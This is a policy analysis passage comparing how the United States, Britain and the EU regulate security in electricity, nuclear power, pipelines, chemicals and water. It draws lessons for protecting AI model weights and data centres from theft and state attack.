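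The administration showed little sign in autumn 2026 of creating an AI sector. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, had argued earlier in the year that AI is a capability that infrastructure makes possible, and that the data centres and communications behind it are "probably critical". He wanted to protect the "crown jewels", the specific systems whose loss would do most harm, rather than treat whole industries as critical (GovCIO Media, *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*). CISA's October strategic plan mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). The White House also left CISA out of its new AI task force, and experts said this could hamper the agency's work with infrastructure companies (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*).

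President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, head of information security at the software company Palantir, to run CISA, and in November the Senate scheduled his confirmation hearing. In *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, McKay (2026) doubts that an agency with so few people can still do its job. A confirmed director would have more authority to argue for CISA to have a role in AI, but the nomination does not commit the administration to designating AI as critical infrastructure.

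### Data centres in Britain and the European Union

Britain designated data centres, but not AI developers, as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Operators gained a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and help coordinating with the emergency services. The government also hoped the status would attract investment. As in the United States, the designation created no security duties.

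Cloud companies already had such duties under British regulations from 2018, but firms that only rented out space and power for other people's servers did not. In November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to close this gap. The bill covered data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company ran the centre only for its own use. Any large AI site would exceed both thresholds.

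The EU went straight to binding rules with its 2022 NIS2 directive, which covers cloud and data-centre companies with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in both turnover and assets, along with many other industries. Covered companies must manage risks to their systems and buildings, including risks from suppliers, and plan how to continue after an attack. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be held liable for breaches of the rules. Countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but most missed the deadline, so enforcement has been uneven.

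| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of data centres | Partly in the IT sector, partly in communications | Critical national infrastructure | "Digital infrastructure" under NIS2 |
| Security duty | None from the status | None from the status; the 2025 bill proposed one | Measures appropriate to the risk |
| Reporting a serious incident | 72 hours, for companies that CISA's rules cover | First notice in 24 hours and a full one in 72, under the bill | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report within a month |
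| Largest fine for weak security | None from the status | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, under the bill | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important companies |

NIS2 addresses the externality directly by requiring a company to consider the social and economic effects of an incident, as well as its own losses, when it decides how much protection is appropriate. The directive does not set how much weight these effects should get, so a lot depends on the national regulator.

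The EU's NIS2 directive has no category for AI developers, although one that sells its models online might count as a cloud provider. It also excludes data centres that a company runs only for itself, so a developer that trains its models in its own data centre could fall outside the data-centre rules. The AI Act would still require that developer to protect its models and the infrastructure they run on. The EU therefore regulates both models and infrastructure without designating AI as a single critical sector.

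### Whether the category is too broad

Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, written in early 2024, objects that critical infrastructure is too broad a category to guide regulation. After the attacks of September 2001, officials wanted information from as many industries as possible, so they defined the sectors broadly. The sectors now include perfume makers, casinos, shopping centres and vanpools. A rule for all critical infrastructure would cover much of the economy. Officials would have to choose which parts to enforce, and companies would not know in advance whether the rule applied to them.

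The Mercatus article is about regulating the use of AI in power grids and hospitals, not about whether AI companies are themselves infrastructure. But the objection also applies to the sector that Kelly and Maksimov propose. That sector would include chip designers and delivery platforms as well as frontier developers, and a single security rule for all of them would be too strict for some or too weak for others.

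A broad designation arguably does little harm as long as it brings only warnings and advice. A small chip designer, for example, loses nothing by receiving threat intelligence it doesn't need. CSC 2.0 (2023), a project that continues the work of a congressional commission on cybersecurity, proposed improving the existing system and clarifying how the government designates sectors, while keeping the partnership between government and industry. A broad designation becomes a problem when Congress attaches duties to it, as it did with incident reporting.

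Both sides of the debate over designation support singling out the most important entities. The Mercatus article favours a short list of systemically important infrastructure, which the original commission proposed in 2020. Kelly and Maksimov want the government to identify the most important entities within the AI sector. Such a list could name the few developers whose models would be most dangerous if stolen or sabotaged, and the data centres that hospitals and banks could not quickly replace. Congress could then impose security duties on those companies alone, whether or not the president made AI the 17th critical infrastructure sector.

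## How security is regulated in other critical industries

The United States already imposes security duties on private companies that run power systems, nuclear plants and pipelines. Chemical plants had such duties until 2023, and water utilities faced a federal cybersecurity requirement for a few months that year. The five regimes differ in the harm they are meant to prevent, who writes the rules, who pays, and how much a company must do to defend against a foreign state.

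| | Harm to prevent | Who sets the duty | Who pays | Who deals with a hostile state | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Widespread blackout | An industry body drafts standards and a federal regulator approves them | Mostly customers, through regulated prices | Companies meet the standards whoever attacks; the government can give emergency orders | Audits and fines, which measure compliance |
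| Nuclear power | Release of radiation; theft of bomb material | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Plant owners, some of whom can pass the cost on | The government, beyond what a private force can reasonably resist | Mock attacks, which test the defences directly |
| Pipelines | Loss of fuel supplies | Transportation Security Administration | Companies, partly through regulated rates | No formal division | Approved plans and inspections, which measure compliance |
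| Chemicals | Release or theft of dangerous chemicals | Department of Homeland Security until July 2023; now each company | Companies | No formal division, though the government used to check staff for terrorist ties | Counts of inspections; no study of what happened when they stopped |
| Water | Loss or contamination of supplies | No general federal cybersecurity standard | Customers and local taxpayers | No formal division | Scans that found serious weaknesses |

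### Electricity

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees while a software fault disabled the alarms. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The blackout was clearly an externality, even though nobody had attacked the grid, because poor maintenance in Ohio cut off customers in New York. The industry's reliability standards were then voluntary, and Congress passed a law in 2005 to make them binding.

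The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, drafts cybersecurity and physical security standards for the electric grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC can order NERC to write a standard but can't write one itself. A violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. This arrangement draws on the companies' knowledge, which Coyne and Leeson think regulators lack. It also gives the industry a large say in its own obligations, as Stigler would have predicted.

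Electricity customers pay most of the cost of security. Regulators set the price of using power lines, and in many states the price of electricity itself, to cover a company's reasonable costs plus a return on its investment. Days after the attacks of September 2001, FERC promised companies that they could recover the cost of prudent extra security. In 2023, on instructions from Congress, it also began offering higher returns on some voluntary cybersecurity spending. Congress evidently thought that recovering costs was not always enough to make companies do more than the standards require.

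The standards apply no matter who the attacker is. Since 2015, the energy secretary has also been able to issue emergency orders to companies if the president declares that an attack threatens the grid, and the law lets them recover the cost of complying.

In 2013 gunmen disabled 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The following March, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a physical security standard, so standards can be written quickly when the regulator insists. Companies get longer to comply. FERC approved a new version of the standard on 10 September 2026, and companies have until 1 October 2028 to meet it, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026).

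Most of the evidence about these standards measures compliance. In 2019 NERC fined one power company $10 million for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards. The fine shows that auditors find violations, but not how much harder the standards have made the grid to attack. By the early 2020s nobody had traced an American blackout to a cyberattack. The standards may be the reason, or states capable of such an attack may have been saving it for a war. Physical attacks have caused blackouts. In December 2022 gunmen damaged two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power. The physical security standard covers only sites whose loss could destabilise the wider grid, so it can exclude substations whose loss would cause only a local blackout like this one.

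### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a plant's duty by describing the attack it must be able to withstand, called the "design basis threat." RAND's security levels are also based on descriptions of attackers. eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* describes attackers who have military training, are willing to die and know which equipment to destroy. They may carry automatic weapons and explosives, bring bombs by land or water, and have help from an employee who disables the alarms or joins the fighting. The threat also includes a cyberattack.

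The rule leaves out the number of attackers and their exact weapons. Those details are in restricted documents, which the NRC can update after its regular threat reviews without changing the rule (NRC, *Design Basis Threat*, 2007). Critics called this secret rulemaking, partly because the industry's lobby group saw drafts that the public did not. The NRC replied that the published rule contained every legal requirement. By that standard, the rule is more open than the secret federal framework for reviewing frontier AI models.

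Regulators treat theft as a separate threat, which applies to two factories in Virginia and Tennessee that handle material suitable for a nuclear weapon. An ordinary power plant has to guard only against sabotage, because its used fuel is too heavy, hot and radioactive to attract thieves.

#### Where the plant's duty ends

The NRC's *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* does not require a plant to have defences designed specifically against an enemy of the country. The NRC's predecessor adopted the rule in 1967, when people feared that Cuba might attack plants in Florida.

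The design basis threat sets another limit, the largest attack that a private security force can reasonably be expected to resist. The NRC insists that the two limits differ, because the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, not on who sent them. A plant must therefore be ready for a team within that limit even if it can't tell whether the team works for a government.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not require nuclear plants to defend against attacks from the air. About 820 of the 919 comments on its proposed rule supported shielding plants with steel beams and cables or a similar barrier. The NRC rejected this, and left active defence to the armed forces and aviation agencies because active defence would require military weapons such as anti-aircraft missiles. Plants must still prepare to limit the damage from an aircraft crash, including large fires and explosions.

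Some commenters argued that if a company's guards could not stop every attack, the government should take over security at nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no power to do this and thought it unwise, because federal guards and the reactor's operators would answer to different organisations when they most needed to work together. The NRC also declined to draw a precise line between the company's duties and the government's, preferring joint plans that would let both respond to any attack.

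A court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, though it may do so when choosing among ways to provide it. Critics suspected that the NRC was still considering cost when it required plants to defend only against threats that a private guard force could "reasonably be expected" to stop. The NRC answered that this limit reflects its threat assessments, its experience and the weapons that private guards may legally have. Weapons laws explain why a plant has no missiles but not why it has 20 guards instead of 40, so the critics have a point.

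Nuclear plant owners pay for their own security. Those with regulated prices can ask to recover the cost from customers, while those that sell electricity in competitive markets have to accept the market price. A government can therefore impose a strict security duty without guaranteeing that every company recovers the cost.

#### Mock attacks

The NRC tests each site every three years. Its inspectors study the defences and then plan an attack with advice from serving members of US special forces. A mock enemy carries out the attack with simulated weapons, trying to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor's core. A second shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

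In 2025 the defenders were effective in 30 of 33 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. From 2018 to 2025 they were ineffective in eight exercises, with no more than two in any year. The NRC rated all eight failures "green", its lowest level of significance, so the ratings alone do not show how serious a failure each exercise simulated.

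Nuclear plants used to fail mock attacks much more often. By 1998 the attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though the owners had strengthened their defences beforehand, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says that 5 to 10% of plants still fail each year. The NRC's figures are slightly better, with no ineffective exercises in 2020 or 2024.

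This improvement is the best evidence from the five industries that regulation made companies more secure. The comparison is imperfect because the rules and the mock attackers changed too. A pass also shows only that a plant can withstand the attack the NRC chose, not a larger one.

Ordinary inspections reveal less about security. Inspectors found 64 problems in 2025, 48% fewer than in 2024. The NRC attributes part of the drop to better results in areas such as cybersecurity, which still accounted for 41 of the 61 problems at power plants. But the number of inspections also fell from 180 to 162, partly because of a government shutdown, and from June 2025 inspectors normally checked only the minimum number of items.

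The NRC has run the mock attacks since 1991 (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026), but they are about to become less independent. In April 2026, its commissioners decided to give companies a larger part in writing the scenarios. After the current three-year cycle, companies will run the exercises themselves and the NRC will only observe (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). The commissioners also reduced cybersecurity inspections from every two years to every three.

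The NRC says its revised inspections will let inspectors judge plants' performance better. Lyman objects that companies can bias an exercise in their favour, and doubts that letting them run the exercises is legal, because Congress required NRC-run exercises by law in 2005. The industry had wanted to run the tests itself since the 1990s, and the NRC's staff had not offered the commissioners that option. The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight if performance declines, but a company-run exercise is less likely to reveal a decline.

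### Pipelines

In May 2021 criminals used a stolen password to get into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Colonial shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Drivers queued for petrol, and some filling stations ran out.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security, relied on voluntary guidelines before it began issuing security directives, which are emergency orders that don't require the usual public consultation. One directive required companies to report attacks, and another, in July 2021, required specific technical measures.

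Pipeline companies complained that these measures did not suit their equipment. A year later TSA rewrote the directive to set the results companies had to achieve and gave them more freedom over the methods. Companies must separate their office network from the computers that run the pipeline, so that either can keep working safely if someone breaks into the other (TSA, 2022). They must also control access to critical systems, watch for intruders and fix known flaws.

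The government has kept renewing these emergency orders. TSA (2023) extended the July 2021 directive with changes that the industry had helped to develop, and extended it again in July 2024, according to DHS. That November, TSA proposed permanent rules for pipelines and railways. According to PolicyRisk (2026), a notice from January 2026 still referred to the directives, which require each critical company to get TSA's approval for a cybersecurity plan and then follow it.

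FERC's 2001 promise on security costs also covered pipelines, so a company that charges regulated rates can ask to recover its security spending. The pipeline directives don't exempt companies from defending against foreign states, as the rules for nuclear plants do.

Approved plans are evidence that a pipeline company is complying with TSA's requirements, and in 2023 DHS's inspector general urged TSA to track even compliance more closely. A better test of security would be to disconnect the company's office network and see whether fuel still flows.

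### Chemicals

Thieves can turn some industrial chemicals into explosives or poison gas. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) therefore began regulating the most dangerous sites under its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme. By 2023 it had classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, the congressional auditor. Each of these had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, computers and background checks. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order a company to correct problems.

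Congress had authorised the programme only for limited periods. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator objected and the Senate did not act before the authority expired. Each company now decides how much security it needs.

Companies particularly miss the checks for terrorist ties. Private employers can't search the government's watchlist, so the programme continuously checked about 500,000 people for them. The service cost the government about $500,000 a year, or a dollar a person. GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary checks, but CISA rejected the recommendation.

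CISA still offers chemical companies free advice and training, but its staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in a year. Alger (2026) reports in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* that the agency is also reducing its services to critical infrastructure more generally.

After the programme lapsed, researchers could have estimated how much it had achieved by comparing the same sites before and after inspections stopped. But CISA had not assessed the effects of the lapse by June 2026, and GAO could not review the old inspection data because CISA no longer kept them in an accessible form.

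CISA instead gave estimates in an HSToday article a few months after the lapse. It said that hundreds of security gaps had probably gone unnoticed and that about 41,000 people had gone unvetted. The 41,000 figure appears to be the old rate of 300 new names a day multiplied by the number of days since the lapse, so we can't tell from it whether any of those people were dangerous.

A CISA official also said that the programme had increased security at chemical facilities by 60%, according to 3E. However, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) found that the government had completed 3,553 inspections by then but was not measuring how much they had reduced the sites' vulnerability. The government's new performance measure compared a company's first security plan with the approved one. If the 60% comes from a similar comparison, it mainly shows how much the plans improved.

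We can learn very little about the programme's effect from the absence of a terrorist attack since 2023. Suppose the programme halved the yearly chance of a major attack from 4% to 2%. The probability of three years without an attack would then be 94% with the programme and 88% without it. The effect of a law against the theft of model weights would be at least as hard to judge.

The programme's coverage was also uncertain. Anderson (2019), a GAO official, told a Senate committee that auditors comparing federal and state records had found sites with ammonium nitrate, an explosive fertiliser ingredient, that had not reported to DHS. Secrecy also kept the programme's data on nearby plants from local emergency committees that needed it. GAO's 2018 report found that 13 of 15 committees had no access.

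### Water

In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reinterpreted an existing rule and told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had exceeded its powers and that small utilities would struggle with the cost. A federal court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

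The next month, hackers linked to Iran took control of equipment at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff had to run it by hand. The withdrawn requirement might not have prevented the attack, since states usually inspect a water system only once every three years.

A 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and to certify to EPA that they have done so. In 2024 EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had recently inspected were violating basic parts of that law. That year EPA's inspector general tested security more directly by scanning 1,062 systems from outside. The scans found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them, which together served about 27 million people.

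Starks (2026) reports in *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that hackers attacked the water sector again in the summer of 2026. They targeted operational technology, the computers that control pumps, valves and other machinery. Government auditors said federal agencies had not taken all the required steps to secure their own operational technology. Geller (2026) reports in *White House sees water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as national blueprint* that in September the White House presented a voluntary water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as a national model.

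Most American water systems are public and small. A security programme costing $50,000 a year adds $50 to each household's annual bill if the system serves 1,000 households, but only five cents if it serves a million. That is a good reason to subsidise small utilities or exempt them from some rules, but it does not apply to frontier AI companies.

### Who should defend AI against a state

An exemption like the nuclear industry's enemy-state rule would work badly for model weights. The armed forces can try to stop an aircraft before it reaches a power plant, but no government agency is positioned to stop a foreign hacker before they reach Anthropic's servers. Only the company can see what is happening inside its own network, so if the law excused it from defending against states, nobody else could do it.

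The design basis threat offers a better model. A regulator could describe an attacker's skills, money and inside help, and require the company to stop any attacker within those limits, whoever employs them. The company would then be responsible for stopping a spy who steals an engineer's password. Intelligence agencies would deal with operations beyond those limits by warning the company, arresting agents or threatening retaliation.

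The limit might start at around SL3, which the leading companies have roughly reached, or at SL4. Neither would require companies to defend against the most capable states, which Anthropic's own safeguards also exclude. But a regulator, rather than the company, would decide which attackers to exclude, and could later revise that decision. The NRC said it might require more of nuclear plants if better defences became available to private guards. Public research of the kind Nevo proposes could similarly allow the government to reasonably demand more of AI companies.

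The nuclear industry's division of security duties suits data centres with almost no change. The armed forces would handle air defence, while the owner would keep intruders out and prepare to limit the damage from a strike, for example with fire protection and spare equipment.

The NRC's objection to federal guards is also relevant to Nevo's plan for jointly run data centres. During a break-in, security officers might want to shut down a system that the company's engineers were trying to keep running for a hospital. The plan would need to specify in advance who makes the final decision.

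### What a thief takes cannot be put back

Electricity standards allow for some equipment failures and are meant to stop them from spreading, so that engineers can restore the supply. That approach suits a data centre, where customers mostly care about how soon the service returns, but it doesn't address model theft, because the thief still has the copy after the developer restores its service.

Nuclear material seems similar to model weights in that its theft could harm people far from the factory. But a factory can discover missing uranium by weighing its stock. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so a similar check would not reveal the theft. A thief can also copy a stolen model as many times as they like, whereas a theft of chemicals yields a limited quantity.

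Security rules for weights therefore have to concentrate on preventing theft. One way is to guard the exit as well as the entrance. Guards at a nuclear factory can stop thieves on their way out with the material, and a limit on outgoing data similarly gives an AI company a chance to stop thieves before they finish copying the weights.

Insiders deserve more attention in AI than in the other industries, because an engineer can take valuable know-how without carrying anything out. The checks on chemical workers are a useful precedent because they relied on records that only the government had. Those checks would not be enough for AI, since a list of suspected terrorists is unlikely to include an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited. Investigating someone's finances and foreign contacts costs much more than a dollar.

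The 2022 law on critical infrastructure calls for companies to report incidents within 72 hours. These reports can help other companies block the same attack, but they can't recover stolen model weights.

### Recovering the cost

Companies can pay for security more easily when their customers can't switch to another supplier. Suppose a power company with 10 million customers must spend $100 million a year on security. Its regulator adds $10 to each customer's yearly bill, and the company recovers the full cost.

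An AI company with 10 million subscribers can raise its price by $10 too, but some will switch to a competitor. Suppose each subscriber pays $240 a year and costs $140 to serve, so the company earns $1 billion a year before paying for security.

| | Subscribers who leave | Earnings before paying for security | Security cost recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can switch, as with the power company | 0% | $1,100 million | $100 million |
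| Every competitor has the same duty | 1% | $1,089 million | $89 million |
| Only this company spends more on security | 5% | $1,045 million | $45 million |

If 10% of customers left, raising the price would lose the company money. A rule that covers all competitors therefore has much of the same effect as a regulated price, because it makes it harder for customers to avoid the increase by switching. The effect would be weaker if customers could switch to foreign developers or free open-weight models that the rule did not cover.

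Utilities with regulated prices earn a return on what they build, so they have a reason to prefer expensive equipment to cheaper measures such as training staff. Regulating AI prices would create the same incentive, and a regulator would have to decide what AI should cost in a market where prices and products change every few months. A subsidy or government contract would be simpler for the part of security that mainly protects outsiders.

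### A few companies that sell worldwide

The NRC could send mock attackers to 18 sites in 2025 because it regulates fewer than a hundred. No agency could test each of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems this way every three years. A regulator could test every frontier developer each year because there are so few, although there are more data centres that hold their models.

The nuclear industry is also small enough to lobby effectively, and after decades of trying it won the right to run its own mock attacks. AI companies are richer than nuclear operators, so regulatory capture is at least as great a danger for AI.

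An American nuclear plant can't move abroad to avoid a rule, and it doesn't compete with Chinese plants for customers. AI developers, by contrast, can train or run models in other countries, and their foreign rivals may not have the same duties. American inspectors also have no automatic right to enter a foreign data centre that holds a copy of an American model. A law could make the developer responsible for the security of its model weights wherever it keeps them, and the developer would then need to write inspection rights into its contracts with cloud companies.

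### Rules that can keep up

Congress passed the incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure in March 2022. CISA was supposed to finish the detailed rules by October 2025 but sent them for final White House review only in October 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Several generations of AI models appeared in that time. A two-year deadline like the one for electricity substations may be acceptable for walls and power supplies, which change slowly, but not for software that protects model weights.

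The nuclear and pipeline regimes each offer a partial solution. Nuclear rules describe the attacker that facilities must defend against, and officials can update the restricted details without changing the rule. Pipeline rules set the result that companies must achieve, so companies can change their methods without asking Congress or waiting for a new regulation. Both approaches need skilled inspectors, and a government can lose them quickly, as CISA lost chemical security staff.

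The following features would be worth copying, or avoiding, in rules for AI.

| Regime | Suits model weights | Suits data centres | Suits neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The same minimum for every competitor | Physical protection of the most important sites; plans to restore service | Cost recovery through regulated prices |
| Nuclear power | A duty defined by the attacker's abilities; independent mock attacks | Air defence by the state and damage limitation by the owner | A general exemption for attacks by enemy states |
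| Pipelines | Required results instead of prescribed products | Keeping essential machinery running when office computers fail | Emergency orders that need renewing every year |
| Chemicals | Government help with vetting staff; stricter duties for the most dangerous holdings | Site security plans and inspections | Legal authority that expires if Congress does nothing |
| Water | Outside scans, as a check for careless mistakes | The same scans, especially for cooling and power controls | A major new duty based on a doubtful reading of an old rule |

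Mock attacks would be particularly valuable for protecting model weights. A company can have every approved security product and still lose its model through an employee or supplier nobody thought to check. A mock attack can reveal that weakness without a real theft. Its value depends on having someone outside the company choose the target and method, because a company that plans its own test may overlook the same weakness twice.
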